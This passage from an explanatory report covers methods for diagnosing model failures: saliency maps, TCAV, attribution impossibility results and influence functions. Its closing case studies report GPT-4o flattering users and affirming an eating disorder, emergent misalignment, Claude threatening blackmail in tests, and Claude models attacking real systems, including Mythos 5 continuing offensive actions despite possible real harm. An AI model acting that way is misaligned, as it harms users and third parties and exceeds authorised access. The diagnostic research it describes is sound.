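The next table gives the results for the tag on the hand X-rays. Its first two columns compare each map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Saliency method | Faulty model, X-ray with tag | Clean model, X-ray with tag | Faulty and clean models compared, X-ray without tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
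| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

A developer who suspects the tag can add it to an X-ray and find that the map highlights it. But the maps also highlighted the tag, though somewhat less strongly, when the model ignored it. In a similar experiment with dog breeds, the gradient map matched the ideal more closely for the clean model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test the model with the tag removed, but it isn't evidence that the model relies on it.

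The last column represents a developer who doesn't suspect the tag and examines X-rays without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. This is less clear on their own scale, where scores between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate only weak similarity. For three of the methods, then, the two models' maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some tools may reveal unknown shortcuts. But it too compares faulty models with clean ones, and a developer who had a clean model would have little need for the diagnosis. Even if she noticed a difference, nothing in an X-ray without a tag would suggest that tags were the cause.

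The saliency methods failed to detect the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it. TCAV, which measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept the user defines with example images, also missed it. TCAV did detect the tag and the stripes when someone thought to test for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the saliency maps.

One study tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. Participants who received only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. Among people without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the median to 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2.

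### Game-playing agents and the causes people infer

A saliency map of a game often suggests a story about the agent's strategy. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Jensen was a member of the Charles River team that had struggled to explain its Amidar agent.

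The three researchers tested some such claims by changing the game. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap through the wall of bricks lets the ball get behind it and score quickly. One agent's saliency map highlighted such a gap, which suggested that the agent had learnt to aim for it. If so, the gap should have remained prominent wherever it was. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the gap became more prominent in some positions and less in others. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, also changed the pattern, so the highlighting depended on where the gap was and not just on whether there was one.

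The maps for an Amidar agent highlighted enemies, and people watching mistakenly thought the highlighting was stronger when the enemies were close. That pattern would have fit the idea that the agent watches for nearby enemies and dodges them. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and how strongly it was highlighted, and moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the maps.

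The maps also highlighted the score displayed on the screen, often as strongly as the player. The researchers fixed the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Every change affected how many points the agent earned, and resetting or randomising the score clearly harmed its performance, so the highlighted score did matter. But the maps looked nearly the same whether the agent played well or badly. They could not show how the agent used the score, for instance whether it was a marker for following a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using saliency maps to explore possible causes and experiments to confirm them.

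### What the impossibility theorem proves

A mathematically better attribution method may not remove the need for experiments. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that one popular family of methods cannot be guaranteed to replace them. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, which scores a feature by its average contribution across many combinations of the other features.

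These methods compare an input with a baseline, such as a blank image or the average of the training data. They are complete, meaning that the scores φ of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)]

They are also linear. If a model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

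Suppose three banks each score loan applicants by income alone, an applicant earns £50,000, and the baseline is an income of zero. For each bank's model, completeness then requires the attribution to income to equal the output at £50,000 minus the output at zero.

| Bank | Output at £0 | At £40,000 | At £50,000 | At £60,000 | Attribution to income | Effect of earning more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
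| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Helps |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Hurts |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | Helps |

Income has the same attribution at Banks A and B, but a pay rise would help the applicant at one and hurt them at the other. At Bank C, income has an attribution of zero, although it affects the output.

The theorem generalises this example. For any two ways a model might respond to small changes in a feature, a model that responds one way can have exactly the same attribution as a model that responds the other way. As a result, no rule that uses only the attribution is guaranteed to distinguish them better than random guessing. If a rule is right at least 90 per cent of the time for every model of one kind, it is right at most 10 per cent of the time for some model of the other kind.

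The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the possible models include functions made of straight pieces joined together, like Bank B's, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, in which case the methods give the right answer. The theorem covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how often these methods give misleading results on real networks.

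Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on five tabular datasets and three image collections, training ten networks on each. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature's value would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The image results matter less in practice because the researchers treated single pixels as features, whereas a developer would usually ask about a whole region, such as a watermark.

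They recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, a user can vary it at random *n* times and record the output. This never raises a false alarm, and the chance of detecting an effect is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the range over which the feature varies, and *L* is the fastest the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five queries give a 92 per cent chance of detection. For ten features that may act together, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to reach 90 per cent, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct queries are therefore an excellent way to test a suspected cause but a poor way to search thousands of pixels for an unknown one.

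*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for rankings of strongly correlated features, and a computer has checked the proof. Suppose a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and two equally accurate models each use a different column. A ranking faithful to both models must change between them, so it can't be stable. A developer who retrains a model may therefore get a different explanation even if its accuracy stays the same.

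### Tracing a failure to the training data

Attribution methods look for causes in the input. But a model may fail because of a few bad training examples, and the most direct way to find them would be to remove each one, retrain and check whether the failure disappears. With a million examples, this would take a million training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the effect without retraining:

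change in test loss ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*L*(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *z* is the training example to remove and *n* is the number of training examples. ∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in parameter space that would increase the loss on *z* fastest, and ∇*L*(test) is the same for the case the model got wrong. The Hessian *H* describes how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters change. When the curvature is larger, the training data constrain the parameters more tightly, so removing one example has less effect.

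Suppose a model predicts that every patient will stay in hospital for θ days, and its loss is ½(θ − *y*)² for a patient who stays *y* days. The 100 training patients stayed 5 days on average, so training sets θ to 5. One of them has a recorded stay of 25 days, possibly a typing error. For a test patient who stayed 3 days, the loss is 2.

For this model, ∇*L* is θ − *y*, which is 2 for the test patient and −20 for the 25-day patient, and *H* is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 25-day patient will change the test loss by (1/100) × 2 × (−20) = −0.40. Removing that patient and retraining actually changes it by −0.38. For a training patient who stayed 6 days, the formula gives only −0.02, so the developer should check the 25-day record first.

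Koh and Liang tested the method by planting a fault in data on 20,000 diabetic patients. The model had to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 patients were under ten, and 3 of them had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and this caused the model to misclassify many children in the test data. They then picked one of these mistakes and calculated how much each training patient had influenced it. The four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

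The model was a logistic regression, so anyone could read its weights, but they did not reveal the fault. Fourteen of the 127 features had larger weights than the feature that marked a patient as a child. Reading a model's weights can therefore show which features it relies on without showing that a relationship is based on data from four people.

The method also helped to find wrong labels, which saliency maps had not done. Koh and Liang swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the emails used to train a spam filter. Checking the emails in order of influence uncovered the errors faster than checking them at random or starting with those that had the highest loss.

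#### Influence in large networks

The formula assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is true of logistic regression but not of deep networks. Researchers also have to approximate the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual effects in a small network with 2,616 parameters.

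Results for larger networks conflict. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones such as ResNet-50. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) argued that the evidence for this fragility is unclear, because the estimates are hard to check in large networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and found its estimates competitive with those of methods that need much more computation.

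Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty over whether training had settled. Their more basic objection is that a change in a language model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

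*MAGIC* (2025) uses a newer approach that avoids the Hessian. It follows the training run backwards, step by step, and calculates exactly how a tiny change in an example's weight would have altered the final output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that MAGIC predicts the effect of removing data almost perfectly, and that the underlying calculation takes about as much computation as training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) did this kind of calculation for models with up to 2 billion parameters.

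The method requires the developer to fix the starting values and the order of the data. It also requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in the data change the result predictably. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that the validity of the method's results depends on the training recipe. The method therefore suits a developer who plans for it, but not a hospital or auditor that has only the finished model.

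### How developers found the causes of recent failures

#### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and received affirmations that celebrated hunger. The update had passed OpenAI's tests, but users complained, and on 28 April OpenAI began to restore an earlier version.

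OpenAI attributed the fault to a difference in how it had trained the two versions. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to reward agreement in the moment, even when it doesn't serve them later. Willison (2025) found this statement short on detail but welcomed OpenAI's longer account, comparing it to a good report on a service outage.

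Diagnosis was relatively easy because OpenAI had a working version to compare with the faulty one and knew what it had changed. Restoring the old version confirmed that the update was responsible, but not which part of it. Confirming that would require retraining the model and changing only how feedback was used.

#### Emergent misalignment

Training a language model on a small set of bad examples in one field can make it behave badly in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. A model trained to write insecure code, for instance, may give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers can produce this fault deliberately, which makes it a good test of diagnostic methods.

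In 2025 Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a cause by using a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's neuron activity before and after the harmful training. The comparison revealed features that corresponded to "personas", or kinds of character. Strengthening a feature for a toxic character produced misbehaviour, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. A character affects answers on every subject, which explains how training on a narrow subject can cause misbehaviour on others.

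Other researchers looked for the cause in the training data. *Concept Influence* (2026) used data that contained insecure code, bad medical advice, mistakes in mathematics or misaligned opinions. It ranked the examples by their estimated influence on two traits, "evil" and sycophancy, then checked the ranking by removing examples and retraining. If the ranking is right, removing the most influential examples should reduce the trait more than removing the least influential ones. Retraining also tests whether removing the examples fixes the model. The experiments showed that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, which labelling each one as good or bad doesn't capture.

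*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) also found that the most damaging examples differ from one model to another, so a list compiled for one model may be of little use for repairing another. The paper cites later evidence that filtering data also reduces misalignment in realistic training sets, where nobody has planted the fault.

Anthropic has given a similar explanation for a fault that nobody planted. Claude had threatened people with blackmail in tests, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced this to internet text portraying AI as evil and intent on its own survival. Anthropic also said that newer models no longer do it. That fix is useful whatever the cause, but it doesn't confirm the explanation, because new training could suppress the behaviour even if it came from somewhere else. Training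 two models that differ only in whether their data includes such text would give stronger evidence.

#### Claude's attacks on real systems

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

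Investigators found these cases in logs of what the models had written and done. The logs also suggested a cause. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and on this account, the models attacked real systems because they wrongly believed the systems were fake.

Anthropic tested whether the false instructions explained the failure by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, then having Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions, so the false instructions are not a complete explanation, at least for Mythos 5. Correcting the network settings would prevent a repeat of the accident but would not remove the model's willingness to continue despite possible real harm. The researchers established this without examining the model's parameters, but the experiment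 doesn't show what inside the model produced that willingness. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could investigate further.
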